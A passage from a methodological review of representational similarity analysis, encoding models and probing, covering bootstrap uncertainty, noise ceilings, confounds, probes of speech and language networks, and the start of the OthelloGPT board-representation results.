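To generalise to new people as well, the researcher resamples both people and stimuli. Doing so directly overstates the uncertainty. Let the variance of the score be 1 from the choice of people, 4 from the choice of stimuli, and 2 from measurement noise together with the way people differ over particular stimuli. The true total is 7. Resampling people alone gives about 1 + 2 = 3, because the noise varies along with the people. Resampling stimuli alone gives 4 + 2 = 6. Resampling both counts the noise three times, which gives 1 + 4 +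 3 × 2 = 11. The corrected two-factor bootstrap combines all three estimates:

2 × (people alone + stimuli alone) − both = 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7

The formula is approximate for small samples, and Schütt and colleagues give an exact version.

RSA has its own noise ceiling, with an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, the researcher averages everyone's RDMs after suitable normalisation and scores the average against each person's RDM. This average is the single RDM that best matches everyone's, so no model that makes one prediction for everybody can do better. For the lower bound, the researcher leaves out each person in turn and scores the average of the other RDMs against that person's. The upper bound tends to be too high and the lower bound too low. If a model scores significantly below the lower bound, it is missing something that people have in common. Otherwise, the researcher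 can't tell from these data what is wrong with it.

Schütt and colleagues tested the whole procedure on simulated fMRI data. They generated responses from one layer of AlexNet, with new images and new simulated people each time, and compared all the layers as candidates. With the corrected bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly beat the true one in only 0.3% of simulations, though this figure would be higher for candidates that resemble each other more. The uncertainty estimates were accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli. With fewer stimuli, the procedure overestimated the uncertainty. With very few people, the basic bootstrap underestimated it, which a simple correction can fix. Resampled recordings from human fMRI and mouse visual cortex gave similar results.

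### When noise looks like structure

Noise makes distances too large on average. If two stimuli evoke the same true response in a voxel, and each measurement has an independent error with variance σ², the expected squared difference is 2σ² rather than 0. Inflating every distance equally would barely affect a correlation between RDMs. But stimuli that appear close together in time share slow drifts, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. Suppose an experiment always shows the cows in one block and the buses in another. Even a region with only drifting noise will then seem to respond similarly to the two cows and differently to the buses, and the category space will match its RDM best.

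Cross-validated distances remove the bias. Instead of squaring the difference between two responses, the researcher multiplies the difference in one scanning run by the difference in another run:

dᵢₖ = (1/P) Σⱼ (uᵢⱼ − uₖⱼ in run 1) × (uᵢⱼ − uₖⱼ in run 2)

If the errors in the two runs are independent, they average out, so two identical responses have an expected distance of zero, though individual estimates can be negative. The most common version, the crossnobis estimator, also adjusts for noise that neighbouring voxels share. Cross-validation can't remove a drift that follows the same course in every run, so the order of the stimuli should change from run to run.

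The results also depend on the distance measure. Responses of (1, 1) and (3, 3) are different by squared distance but identical by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. If a region responds to two stimuli with the same pattern but more strongly to one, squared distance separates the stimuli and cosine distance does not. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures pick out different mechanisms as shared between brains and networks, and that nothing in the method determines which is relevant. Researchers comparing feature spaces can at least choose the measure in advance and report whether the ranking holds under another.

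### Matching distances from different features

If the volunteer had seen only near cows and far buses, the category space and the distance space would have had identical RDMs. The two spaces would then get the same score in every region, however much data was collected. Natural photographs seldom confound two features so completely, but partial confounds are common, as in the photographs where distant scenes had more fine horizontal detail.

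Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested how badly this could mislead. They trained one network to classify ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained a second network on the same photographs with a single coloured pixel added to each, at a position that indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that categories with similar activations in the first network had pixels close together. The second network classified perfectly when the pixel was present and almost at chance when it was absent, so it had learned little about the objects. Yet on photographs with the pixel, its RDM matched the first network's about as well as the RDMs of two ordinarily trained networks match each other.

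They repeated this with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small patch matched the monkey RDM as well as a network trained on natural images. When they moved the patches to positions unrelated to the monkey RDM, the network's match to it fell significantly.

The researchers engineered these confounds by using the target RDM to place the pixels and patches. In a last study, they placed the pixels using no brain data, only the hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near each other, inanimate things elsewhere, and faces apart from bodies. The network still matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained one did. Many real features, such as colour or texture, could follow the same hierarchy.

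The brain responses were recorded to the original photographs, which had no added patches or pixels, so the brains can't have used those features. The simulations therefore show that two systems can score as highly similar while using entirely different features, though not that confounds produced the scores in published studies, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge. They object to inferring similar mechanisms from similar RDMs, but they consider RSA useful when each model RDM expresses a clear hypothesis about a stimulus property. Ramirez (2026) is more critical of RSA in *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles*.

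Even without confounds, a significant match is weak evidence for a feature space. Physically very similar stimuli tend to be similar in almost any representation, so most RDMs of the same stimuli correlate positively. Schütt and colleagues consider a test against zero easy to pass and recommend comparing each model with competing models and with the noise ceiling.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, their reply to a broader critique by Jeffrey Bowers and others of neural networks as models of vision. They argue that researchers should compare many models, report their failures along with their relative successes, and test them on stimuli for which they make different predictions. For feature spaces, researchers can calculate the model RDMs before recording and choose stimuli that make them as different as possible.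 *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* did this with 256 stimuli that varied in contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation, so that the four model RDMs were almost uncorrelated (about −0.01). This is harder with photographs, which will still contain confounds that nobody thought to measure.

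## Whether the best-predicting feature space is the one represented

Most researchers compare how well feature spaces predict responses in order to learn what a brain region represents. Naselaris and colleagues reason that if a feature space correctly describes how a region turns stimuli into responses, a linear model built on it will predict new responses well. A researcher who keeps testing feature spaces should therefore eventually find one that predicts everything except the noise. They call a model built on that space a complete functional description, because its features would include everything the region represents.

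This reasoning goes from a correct feature space to good predictions. A researcher with data has to go the other way, from the good predictions of some feature space A to the claim that the region represents A. That step needs four premises:

1. A predicts held-out responses better than its rivals do.
2. The comparison was fair in the size of the spaces, their penalties and their construction.
3. The true representation is among the candidates, or close to one of them.
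4. A linear map from features to responses is the right standard.

### What a win shows

Predicting better than chance is little evidence that a model's features are the ones represented. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the mistake of treating it as strong evidence the single-model-significance fallacy. They compare it to concluding from a significant linear correlation that a relationship is a straight line, when the correlation shows only that the two variables are related. Even a bad model can explain significant variance if it has enough fitted weights. In the passage experiments, sentence length and position explained significant variance without describing what any sentence meant.

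The best-predicting feature space may also differ from voxel to voxel. Naselaris and colleagues describe a 2009 study from their laboratory that fitted two models to every voxel, one based on Gabor wavelets and one based on labels for the kind of scene. The wavelet model predicted responses in early visual areas as well as the label model predicted responses at later stages. If one feature space predicts best for 60 voxels in a region and another for the remaining 40, the regional average may favour the first and be wrong about those 40.

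A fair comparison depends partly on matters covered in earlier sections, such as giving each space its own penalty and building the rival descriptions in more than one way. It also depends on the amount of data. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that an encoding model's score is only a lower bound on how much of the response a feature accounts for, because the model may be too simple to capture the whole relationship or there may be too little data to fit it.

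The score may fall further below the true value for one space than for another. Suppose a region follows a space with 2,000 features, which would explain 40% of the variance if the weights were known exactly. A correlated space with 20 features could explain at most 25%. With 1,000 stimuli, the small space might reach 23% and the large one only 15%, so the wrong space would predict better. Refitting both models on growing portions of the data can reveal this, because the small space's score will level off while the large one's is still rising.

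### When the true description is not on the list

When a model leaves out the feature a neuron represents, a related feature can seem to be the one represented, as location did with the head-direction cells. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a neuron responds only to red apples, and a researcher looking for a representation of ripeness never considers colour. If half the apples are red, and 90% of the red ones and 10% of the green ones are ripe, ripeness correlates with the neuron's response at 0.8 and so explains 64% of the variance. It would predict the response much better than size or weight if those varied independently of colour, but it adds nothing once colour is in the model.

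The same thing can happen with dozens of features. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that responds only to faces. A set of semantic descriptions that doesn't include faces may still predict the voxel, because in combination the descriptions can capture the settings in which faces tend to appear.

Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018) argue in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations* that a feature space can also predict brain activity when the brain represents the information in a different but correlated form. In one simulation, they treated the 17 binary digits of each number up to 99,999 as 17 voxels and used the number's five decimal digits as the features. They fitted linear regressions to 90% of the numbers and predicted the binary patterns of the rest. On average, a prediction was closer to the correct pattern than to 70% of the patterns it was compared with,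 where guessing would give 50%.

The decimal features predict the code because some of the binary digits depend closely on them. The leading binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so it mostly follows the first decimal digit, and a linear map from the decimal digits explains about 68% of its variance. The last binary digit is 1 when the number is odd, and the same map explains only 3% of its variance. A researcher who tested only decimal features would get a significant result and wrongly conclude that the code is decimal.

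The noise ceiling can reveal that a feature is missing. Ripeness explained 64% of the variance in a neuron without noise, so the unexplained 36% would show that something was absent from the list. But if every red apple in the experiment were ripe and every green one unripe, ripeness would explain all the variance. A model that reaches the ceiling is therefore complete only for the kind of stimuli in the experiment. Its features are also not unique, since a rotated set would score the same. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy", which they credit to Diedrichsen, for treating a model's success as evidence for the particular features chosen.

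### How much freedom the map should have

A linear map keeps a researcher from crediting the features with distinctions that the map has learned to make. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also treat the map as a model of the measurement. An electrode array records a sample of neurons and a voxel averages over many, so we shouldn't expect one model unit to match one voxel.

Researchers still have to choose how freely the map may combine the features. RSA with fixed features allows no reweighting, while an encoding model lets every voxel weight the features in any proportions. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest compromises, such as one weight per feature or layer for the whole region.

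Storrs and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. Twenty-four people looked at 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places, and the researchers calculated RDMs for the inferior temporal cortex. They compared these with nine networks built to classify photographs, which had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. Each network was tested both after training on 1.2 million labelled images and with random weights.

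To fit the features, the researchers used 3,020 other photographs to find the 100 strongest components of each layer, then found the combination of these components that best matched the human RDMs. Every score came from 12 pictures and five people not used in the fit. The table gives the share of explainable variance in the ranked distances, averaged across the nine networks. In all four cases, the researchers also fitted a weight for each whole layer.

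| | Features in their original proportions | Features reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | about 20% | 48% |

Training and reweighting each helped by a similar amount, and combining them helped by far more than the sum of the two effects. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on object recognition gives a network useful features but in the wrong proportions. In the table, a random network with reweighted features did about as well as a trained network without reweighting. A modest score for a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the brain shares the network's learned features.

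Once trained and reweighted, the nine networks were practically equivalent, with differences no larger than the variation in how well one person's data predicts another's. Without reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs differed by more than that. Neither depth nor accuracy at classifying photographs predicted which network would match the brain better.

Storrs and colleagues' explanation is that the networks' common design matters more than their differences. All nine pass an image through many layers of nonlinear filters, each of which sees a limited part of the image. They add that a good score means only that these pictures and recordings revealed no clear discrepancy. Reweighting must also be part of the explanation, because it removes differences that could have distinguished the networks. For example, suppose two networks both detect edges at every orientation, but in one of them most units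 respond to vertical edges. The two would make different predictions with fixed features and almost the same predictions with reweighted ones.

Reweighting also changed which layers seemed to match which region. Storrs and colleagues repeated the analysis for the primary visual cortex, whose similarity structure is very different, and again all nine networks predicted it well. Before reweighting, the best layers for both regions were a little over halfway through the network. After reweighting, they were about 48% of the way through for the primary visual cortex and 70% for the inferior temporal cortex, which fits the usual view that later areas represent more complex features.

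The right standard depends on the question. The original proportions matter if the question is whether learning to recognise objects would produce a brain-like mixture of features. Reweighting is reasonable for studying how complex a region's features are, and the measurement may have distorted the proportions anyway. A researcher who writes that a region represents a network's features should say which standard the network met.

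### A test with a known answer

Nine networks may score equally well because they are equally good models, or because the method can't distinguish them. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found a similar tie on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from monkeys. In three of the four visual areas, the scores of very differently designed networks had a standard deviation below 0.03. In the fourth, the primary visual cortex, networks built to imitate its known properties scored clearly higher.

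To find out whether the method was at fault, they replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew:

1. Choose one of six networks as the "brain" and record up to 3,000 units in each layer while it processes 3,200 images of synthetic objects.
2. Take all six designs as candidates. The matching candidate has the same design and the same training images as the target, but started from different random weights.
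3. Predict each recorded unit from every layer of every candidate by ridge regression with nested cross-validation, and keep each candidate's best layer.
4. Check whether the matching design wins.

Three of the six designs were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The others were a recurrent network, which feeds activity back into earlier steps; a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image at once; and a "mixer", which alternates between combining image patches and combining features. The conditions were better than any possible with brain recordings, because there was no noise, the correct design was always among the candidates, and for the mixer the matching candidate even had identical weights.

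The correct design scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of three of the targets. For some layers of ResNet18, a convolutional network, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest. A researcher who treated ResNet18 as an unknown brain would have wrongly concluded that it contained feedback connections. In other layers the correct design scored highest, but not significantly higher than a wrong one.

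Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment, which is closely related to RSA because it is the cosine similarity between two centred second-moment matrices. It gave the correct design the highest score for every target, although some wrong designs came close. The margin grew when they used all the units in each layer instead of a sample.

No real candidate matches the brain in every detail, so they then tested whether the method could at least tell a convolutional network from a transformer. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, this time leaving the target's exact design out of the candidates. The last two columns of the table give the number of layers in which the two families did not differ significantly.

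| Target | Layers in the analysis | Tied under regression | Tied under kernel alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 1 | 7 |

The scores of individual networks from the two families overlapped in almost every layer, so a researcher who tested only one or two of each could easily have picked the wrong family.

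These results weaken conclusions about mechanism more than conclusions about features. Two networks with different designs can learn nearly the same features, in which case a comparison of their features should end in a tie. Han and colleagues mention a comparison of models of face-selective responses in monkeys in which a "2D morphable model" predicted best. Some of the model's operations have no obvious counterpart in neurons and synapses, but its variables may still describe well what face-selective neurons respond to, even if the brain computes them in another way.

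But Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from a different random start. They suspect that these scores are already close to their limit for telling designs apart. A model that matched the brain in design might score no higher than current models.

### Information that nothing uses

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises concern how responses relate to stimuli, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that activity represents something only if it serves to convey that information to other parts of the brain. As Pohl and colleagues point out, activity could spread from one area to a neighbour that plays no part in the task. An encoding model would then predict the neighbour's activity well, though nothing downstream depends on it.

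The best evidence that the brain uses the information in a region's activity comes from changing that activity directly. In a 1990 experiment, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in area MT of the monkey brain that prefer a particular direction of motion. The stimulation biased the animals' reports of what they saw towards that direction. Most such experiments are invasive, so studies of human volunteers rarely include one. An encoding study alone can show that a region's activity varies with certain features, but the claim that the region represents those features depends on what other experiments have shown about it.

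### Stimuli on which the candidates disagree

Naselaris and colleagues recommend natural scenes because one set of photographs can test many feature spaces. But features in natural scenes are correlated, which is why most of the explained variance in the scene areas was shared. Suppose a voxel follows feature A, and feature B correlates with A at 0.9 across the photographs. If the noise ceiling on R² is 0.20, A can reach 0.20 and B can reach 0.16, a difference that noise could easily hide. With stimuli in which A and B were uncorrelated, B would score zero.

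Researchers can select such a set from existing pictures. For their 2018 study *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, Iris Groen and colleagues chose scenes before recording so that the correlations between three models were low. One model described the objects in a scene, another the actions a person could perform there, and the third used features from a deep network. Only the network features made a unique contribution in the brain's scene areas, but the possible actions contributed uniquely to people's judgements of how similar the scenes were. Simpler stimuli allow tighter control. Pohl and colleagues cite experiments on the number of dots in a display, in which neurons still carried information about number when the density, shape and total area of the dots were held fixed.

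The other way is to make new stimuli. In a 2020 study, Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte synthesised "controversial stimuli", images whose pixels are adjusted until two networks confidently classify them differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7. They did this for networks that recognise handwritten digits and for networks that recognise objects in small photographs, then asked people what they saw. Networks that also model what images in general look like predicted the answers better than networks trained only to assign labels, but none of the networks fully explained the answers. The study tested models of people's judgements, but the same method can select stimuli for brain-scanning experiments.

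Han and colleagues suggest a similar test for architectures. If every unit in a network receives input from the whole image, widely separated parts of a picture can affect each other's processing early on, which they can't do if the connections are local. An experiment could look for that interaction directly instead of measuring the overall fit.

Stimuli help separate the candidates when the candidates predict different responses to them, whether or not the stimuli look strange. Han and colleagues identified the correct network better with photographs and synthetic objects than with images of texture and noise, even in the early layers. (The texture set had only 135 images, against at least 3,000 in each of the others, which may explain part of the difference.) Photographs collected from the web worked about as well as images from the set the networks had been trained on, and often better.

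Testing on stimuli for which the candidates make different predictions partly addresses the problem of assuming that the true representation is among them. It can eliminate a candidate that had scored well only because it was correlated with the right one. It can also show that every candidate is wrong, if they all score well below the noise ceiling, as happened with the controversial images. The same candidates might all have looked adequate on ordinary photographs.

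Choosing stimuli to separate correlated features works only for features that someone has thought of. A researcher who adds ripe green apples and unripe red ones can separate ripeness from colour. But if the neuron responds to softness, ripeness will keep predicting its responses best until someone includes a soft unripe apple. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same difficulty with a region whose activity separates cats from dogs, since either ear shape or eye shape could support the distinction. They suggest using artificial images that contain only some of the distinctive features, but researchers still need a list of features to choose from.

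## Encoding models fitted to artificial networks

A researcher who studies an artificial network can record every unit, show the network as many inputs as the analysis needs, and get the same activations every time. Noise and small samples, which cause much of the trouble in brain recordings, therefore matter far less. Choosing the features is still just as hard. Most researchers who probe networks don't compare features with encoding models.

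### Why most probes decode

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for understanding networks, defines a probe as a decoder. Decoding suits the question many researchers start with, which is whether the activations contain particular information. For example, a decoder can directly test whether a speech network's activations reveal who is speaking, which matters for privacy. Decoding also needs only one label per input, and the decoder can ignore everything else that varies in the activations.

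A decoder can succeed without using activity unrelated to the property it decodes, so its success is weak evidence of what the network mainly represents. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property that researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs. They also describe a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", in which a flexible enough decoder could name objects from the activity of the retina, although the retina doesn't recognise objects. Similarly, if each layer of a network is calculated from the one before, an unlimited decoder could recover from an early layer anything that it could recover from a later one.

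A decoder can also succeed by using a variable that correlates with the target. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that has learned to identify words can label parts of speech correctly even if the network doesn't represent grammar.

### Matching the direction to the question

Ivanova and colleagues recommend choosing between decoding and encoding probes according to the goal of the study. They suggest decoders for testing whether a property is present in a layer and whether later layers could easily use it, and encoders for comparing feature sets. Two feature sets may be equally easy to decode from a layer, but the one that explains more of the variance in the activations is probably closer to what the layer represents. If phonetic features predict a layer's activations better than syntactic ones, they would call the layer closer to a phonetic processor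 than to a syntactic one. Neuroscientists also infer what a system represents from how well features predict its activity, and the inference needs the same premises in both cases.

They warn that a much more complex feature set will usually fit better, as in their example of a set that lists every letter of a sentence. They also warn about feature sets that determine each other. Suppose one description of a board game labels each piece black or white, another labels it mine or yours, and both include whose turn it is. Either description can be calculated from the other, so an unlimited probe would predict the activations equally well from both. A linear probe can't convert between them, because the meaning of "black" flips with every turn, so it can tell them apart.

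### Rebuilding a speech network's activations

Shen and colleagues put the proposal into practice. Their main speech network, wav2vec2, has 12 transformer layers of 768 units and was trained on 960 hours of unlabeled audiobooks. They also used a version tuned to transcribe speech, another that they tuned to identify speakers, and the text network BERT. They described each moment of speech with five feature sets.

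| Feature set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of a short stretch of sound, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | The probability of each speech sound at that moment |
| Speaker | One column per speaker |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's syntax tree, depth of the whole tree, position of the word, number of words |
| Lexicon | A static word vector of 100 numbers |

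Shen and colleagues used 100 hours of recorded audiobooks. From each utterance, they sampled up to 15 short frames of sound for the speech networks and up to 10 word pieces for BERT, which gave about 230,000 speech samples and 180,000 text samples. For every layer, they fitted a ridge regression on 80% of the samples to predict the activations from all the features, and measured its unexplained variance, 1 − R², on the rest. They then removed one feature set, refitted the model and took the rise in unexplained variance as that set's unique variance.

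The decoding probe identified speakers more accurately than speech sounds. But in the same network, removing the acoustic features from the encoding model lowered its performance more than removing speaker identity did, at every layer. Removing the phonetic features also lowered performance more than removing speaker identity did.

The two results are compatible. Suppose one unit in a layer of 100 follows the speaker, the other 99 follow the speech sound, and all of them vary equally. A decoder can identify the speaker perfectly from the one unit, although speaker identity accounts for only 1% of the layer's variance. Speaker identity's small contribution also doesn't seem to result from the encoding model attributing its effect to acoustic features. A linear classifier identified the speaker from the acoustic and phonetic features only 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.4% for always guessing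 the most common speaker.

Tuning the network changed the encoding probe's results. In the version tuned to transcribe speech, speaker identity contributed less than in the original, and in the upper layers phonetic features contributed more and acoustic features less. In the version tuned to identify speakers, the full set of features explained nearly all the variance in the last four layers. Without speaker identity, the remaining features explained almost none of it, while removing acoustic or phonetic features made hardly any difference. A decoder could still recover speech sounds from those layers with some success.

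The result for the speaker-tuned version is most useful as a check on the method, because Shen and colleagues tuned it on the same 100-hour collection that supplied the probing data. The network had learned to identify those speakers, and the encoding probe found speaker identity where the tuning should have put it. Probing gave similar results for the original wav2vec2 and a network that other researchers had tuned to identify speakers in a different collection. Shen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar recordings or a different tuning procedure could explain this.

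### Syntax beside word identity

The second experiment tested whether networks represent syntactic information that the words alone don't provide. Removing the syntactic features always raised the unexplained variance, even with the word vectors still in the model. Removing the lexical features raised it more, in BERT and in both the original and the transcription-tuned wav2vec2. Both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech networks. Tuning for transcription made wav2vec2's activations somewhat harder to predict overall, but it increased the contributions of both words and syntax.

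The experiment by Shen and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the correlation between syntax and words can't fully explain why syntax is decodable. The word vectors are an imperfect stand-in for word identity. A linear model could predict part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, so some of the decodability attributed to syntax may come from word identity that the vectors don't express linearly.

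The syntactic set also includes the word's position and the number of words in the utterance. Similar simple features mattered a great deal in the passage experiments. BERT, like GPT2-XL, adds a vector for each position, so position should predict its activations whether or not the model represents grammar. Moving position and length into a separate feature set would show how much of the syntactic contribution remains without them.

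### The study by the standards of brain research

Shen and colleagues split their samples at random within each speaker and describe no rule that kept the frames of one utterance together. If they assigned frames one at a time, almost every test frame had neighbours from the same utterance in the fitting data, with the same voice, room and microphone. Holding out whole stories prevents this leak in brain recordings.

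This leak probably had little effect on the encoding scores. A feature set can benefit from it only by identifying the utterance, as the columns of OASM identified passages, and none of these five sets comes close. The leak is more likely to affect the decoding probe, because its inputs are the activations themselves. The probe could learn what the frames of one recording have in common and use that to identify the speaker. Some of its 94.5% accuracy on speakers may therefore come from recognising recordings. Testing it on unseen utterances, or better still unseen book chapters, would show how much.

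They also reported each decoder at the layer where it did best on the test data. The resulting bias is small with so many test frames, but choosing the layer on validation data avoids it. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), a decoding study of networks trained on brain recordings, does this and reports the test score for the chosen layer. It also requires each probe to beat controls with shuffled and random targets by a margin fixed in advance.

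Each encoding model had a single ridge penalty, chosen by cross-validation and shared by all the feature sets. A shared penalty can shrink the speaker weights much more than the acoustic weights. With about 250 speakers, the column for one speaker contains a 1 in only about 740 of the 184,000 fitting frames, so its sum of squares is about 740, compared with 184,000 for an acoustic column with a variance of one. If features are roughly uncorrelated, a penalty of 1,000 keeps 99% of the acoustic weight but only 42% of the speaker weight. The probe would then understate the contribution of speaker identity, which was minor in the results. A penalty of 10 would keep 99% of both. With so much data, cross-validation probably chose a fairly small penalty, but banded ridge regression would avoid the problem by giving each feature set its own penalty.

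The feature sets also differ in size, which affects their measured contributions. In the appendix, Shen and colleagues reduced the 100-dimensional word vectors to their strongest components and fitted the models again. With 25 components, the same number as the acoustic features, the word vectors kept on average about 57% of their original contribution, and with 10 components about 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore advise caution in ranking different features, and put more trust in comparisons of the same feature across networks. For example, it is safer to claim that transcription tuning reduces the contribution of speaker identity than to claim that words matter more than syntax.

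As another control, Shen and colleagues shuffled the rows of a feature set instead of removing it, which kept the number of columns the same but broke the link to the activations. The results were almost the same as with removal. This shows that extra columns don't improve the score merely by being there, but it doesn't make a set of 100 informative columns comparable with a set of 25. Guo and colleagues had a similar problem in their brain study with a feature space of about 6,700 semantic features, and compared it with random selections of the same number of features.

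### Conditional probing

Researchers can also control for a correlated variable while decoding. To test whether a network's activations carry information about a word's part of speech beyond what the word alone reveals, they usually train one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, such as static word vectors, and subtract the scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show how this can fail. If the activations contain the part of speech only for ambiguous words, which are fairly rare, they do worse than the baseline, and the subtraction wrongly suggests that they add nothing.

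Their remedy is to give the baseline to both probes:

conditional score = Perf(baseline and activations) − Perf(baseline)

Perf is the probe's performance on data not used for training. If it is the negative of the average log loss, the difference is in bits. Suppose that a probe predicts the part of speech with an average log loss of 0.4 bits from the word vector, 0.6 from the activations and 0.1 from both. The ordinary comparison gives −0.2 and the conditional score 0.3 bits.

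Hewitt and colleagues tried this on two language networks, ELMo and RoBERTa, using each network's first layer of word vectors as the baseline. In ELMo, information about part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second on the ordinary comparison, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with the conditional score. In RoBERTa, the ordinary comparison suggested that this information fades in the later layers. The conditional score showed that the part already available from the word fades, while the part that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. For names of people and places and for sentiment, the two methods gave similar results.

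The conditional score is the decoding counterpart of unique variance and has a similar weakness, because it controls only for what the probe can extract from the baseline as supplied. It also can't be used to rank different properties, because a label with more possible values allows a larger gain in bits.

### When a small share matters

An encoding probe can rank properties, but a network may represent a low-ranked property well. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, tested this on a small transformer trained on an artificial language. A program generates each sentence by starting with one symbol and repeatedly replacing every symbol with two, until there are 32. Each sentence therefore has 32 visible symbols and 31 hidden ones, and the researchers know them all. They regressed the activations on all 63 symbols at once, fitting on about 262,000 sentences and testing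 on 65,000 others.

In the third layer, a decoder could read one hidden symbol, the ancestor of the first eight visible symbols, almost perfectly, although that symbol explained no more than about 10% of the variance in the activations. Decoders could also partly recover symbols that the activations didn't separately represent. Where a layer represented the two symbols of a pair, a linear decoder recovered 11 to 23% of the variance of the symbol that had generated them, only because the three are correlated. Given enough data, the joint regression assigns exactly zero weight to such a symbol if the activations depend only on one of the others.

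Even with every variable included, the regression left up to about 45% of the variance unexplained where the activations represented symbols from several levels at once. This variance came from combinations of symbols, not noise, and a sum of separate effects can't capture those combinations. An encoding probe can therefore score below 1 even when no variable is missing.

Small shares of variance are common in language networks too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction a probe used to tell true from false statements accounted for 1.01% of the activation variance on one task and 0.67% on another. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 78 English words that serve as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", in six language networks. The word's identity accounted for 19 to 38% of the variance in the activations, while its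 use as a noun or a verb accounted for only 1 to 3%. Particular combinations of the two, such as "walk" as a verb, accounted for a further 2 to 8%. When they removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, a probe could still tell the two uses of a word apart with up to 94% accuracy.

Shares of variance also depend on how the researcher scales the activations. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction holds 93 to 94% of the variance in two layers of the language network Pythia-1.4B, so a feature unrelated to that direction can explain at most 7%. In the image network DINOv2, where one direction holds 96.2%, a model that reconstructs the activations left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the variance outside that direction. Houghton and colleagues largely avoided this problem by dividing each unit's activations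 by their standard deviation. Rescaling doesn't change how well least squares predicts each unit, but it changes how much each unit counts in a score for the whole layer.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that regression probes fitted without a penalty can also put large weights on directions that have no effect on the network's output. Researchers have to change the activations to learn what the network uses, as they do with brain activity.

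### Writing the same prompt as different variables

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, combined an encoding model with changes of this kind. They gave the language network GPT-2 Small prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". They described each prompt with three variables: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. They then approximated each activation as a sum:

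activation ≈ mean + vector for the repeated name + vector for the other name + vector for the order

Makelov and colleagues use a linear encoding model with one column for every value of every variable. They got their best vectors by averaging the activations of all prompts that share a value and subtracting the overall mean. This works because the three variables are independent in their prompts, and they recommend least squares in general. Many researchers fit the simplest model of this kind, with a single yes-or-no label, without calling it an encoding model. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that regressing activations on such a label gives the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

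They tested the vectors by editing the activations. For instance, to change the other name from Mary to Anna, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Anna. They then checked whether the network predicted the same next word as when they inserted the activations from a prompt that contained Anna. The predictions matched more than 80% of the time in every part of the network they tested. For the repeated name, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the predictions often matched even without an edit.

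They also tried describing the prompts by the first, second and third name in the sentence. This contains the same information as the original description, because the three names in order determine which is repeated and which comes first, and vice versa. But it approximated the network's behaviour poorly. An additive model of the three names has only one vector for "Mary comes first" and must add it whether Mary is the answer or the repeated name. A third description, which gave each name a separate vector for each order, did no better than the original, and its fitted vectors essentially reproduced the original ones. A probe flexible enough to compare the names could have used any of the three descriptions equally well.

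## Which practices carry over to choosing a probe target

The best-known example of how much the choice of target variable matters is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, although it was never given the rules or a picture of the board.

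### One board, two descriptions

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training decoding probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with 27 to 29% for an untrained network. Probes with one layer of nonlinear units cut the error to 1.7% at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

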